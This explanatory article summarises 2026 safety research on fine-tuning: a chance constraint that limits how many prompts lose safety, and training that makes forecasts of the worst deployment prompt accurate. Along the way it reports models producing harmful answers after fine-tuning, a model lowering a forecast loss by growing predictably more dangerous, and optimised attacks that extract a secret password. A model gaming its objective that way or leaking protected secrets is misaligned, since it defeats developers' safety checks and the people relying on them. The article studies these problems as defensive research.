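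Two other training methods also target a tail, but it consists of rare prompts rather than unlikely answers to one prompt. If the harmful answers to a rare prompt are among its most likely answers, discarding the unlikely ones does not remove them.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) defines a tail by the model, the measure of behaviour and the distribution of prompts together, so the same model's tail can differ between sets of prompts. It reports risky behaviour in every model tested, including ten open-weight ones.

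#### Limiting how many prompts get worse

Fine-tuning a safe model for a new task can make it less safe, even if the new data is harmless. Developers often try to prevent this by limiting the average loss of safety over a set of prompts. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) point out that a good average can hide large losses on a few prompts. They propose a chance constraint, which limits the share of prompts on which the model becomes noticeably less safe.

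For each prompt i in a safety dataset, they measure how much less likely the model has become to give a particular safe answer:

Δᵢ = log p_before(safe answer) − log p_after(safe answer)

The chance constraint allows Δᵢ to exceed a threshold τ for at most a share α of the prompts. In the main experiments, τ is 0.1 and α is 0.05, so no more than 5% of the safe answers may lose more than about a tenth of their probability. If Δᵢ is 0.9 for 10 prompts out of 100 and 0 for the rest, the average is 0.09, which would satisfy an average limit of 0.1. The chance constraint rejects this model because Δᵢ exceeds τ for 10% of the prompts.

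Counting the prompts above a threshold gives no gradient to train on, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with the average of

max(1 + β × (Δᵢ − τ), 0)

and require this average to be at most α. At each training step, they follow the ordinary fine-tuning direction if it is compatible with the constraint. Otherwise, they make the smallest change to the direction that restores compatibility.

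With their main settings, β = 10 and τ = 0.1, the expression simplifies to max(10 × Δᵢ, 0). The constraint then becomes

average of max(Δᵢ, 0) ≤ 0.005

This guarantees the original condition, since if more than 5% of the prompts had losses above 0.1, the average would exceed 0.005. But in this form it is a strict limit on the average loss, and gains on some prompts can't cancel losses on others. Every prompt that has become worse gets the same weight in the correction, regardless of the size of its loss. The method therefore focuses less on the tail of prompts than its description suggests, at least with these settings.

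In the main experiments, the researchers first trained three models on safe answers and then fine-tuned them on ordinary tasks, with harmful examples making up half of the data. They generated one response to each of 700 new harmful prompts and counted it as harmful if a classifier gave harm a probability above 0.4. These are the results when the task was to classify the sentiment of film reviews:

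| Model | Original | After safety stage | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 43.0% | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.4% | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% |

The constraint kept the rate of harm close to its level before fine-tuning, as intended. But Llama still produced harmful responses to more than three-quarters of the prompts. The initial safety stage had made two of the three models worse by this measure, and the constraint preserved that increase in harm.

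Holding a model close to its earlier behaviour also limits what it can learn. After the safety stage, Qwen-3.5-4B had 17% accuracy on school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning then raised this to 63% without the constraint and 27% with it.

The constraint applies to the probability of a safe answer, wherever that answer ranks, so it can protect the centre as well as the tail. However, it preserves the starting model's behaviour rather than improving it. If harmful answers are already at the centre for many prompts, other training has to lower their probability first.

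#### Making the worst prompts predictable

Jones and colleagues forecast how risky the worst prompt in deployment will be by drawing a line through the highest risk scores in a test set and extending it. This fails if deployment includes a rare and dangerous kind of prompt that the test set lacks. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. The risk score in that test was based on the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word.

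They propose changing the model so that the same forecast becomes accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They then minimise the forecast's error on the highest deployment scores:

loss = sum over j of wⱼ × (forecast of the j-th highest score − actual j-th highest score)²

where wⱼ is the weight given to each rank.

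This loss measures only accuracy, so a model can reduce it by becoming more dangerous in a predictable way. In one test without safeguards, the average squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a harmful output rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block any part of the gradient that would raise a prompt's risk score. (An update can still raise a score indirectly, because all prompts share the model's parameters.)

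In the main language-model experiment, the model had instructions never to reveal a password. About 0.3% of the prompts were optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a simulated deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. The training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only minimised the risk. Both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of revealing the password by about 40 orders of magnitude.

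A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the total squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. In one set, the forecast of the highest probability was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low before training and within 0.3 afterward.

A better forecast helps a developer decide whether a model is safe enough to release, but the forecast can improve while the model stays unsafe. If the worst prompt has a harmful mass of 0.9, an accurate forecast reveals the problem, but something else must move that prompt's centre. The main version can do this itself because it also lowers risk scores, whereas the minimal version tries to leave them mostly unchanged.

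The risk scores in the language-model experiments cover only the first token of a response, so training could have moved the harm to later tokens. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer responses from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model in a harder variant of the password game. The original model revealed the password in 388 responses, including 170 where it appeared only after the first token. Neither the model trained for accurate forecasts nor the one trained simply to minimise risk revealed it in any response.
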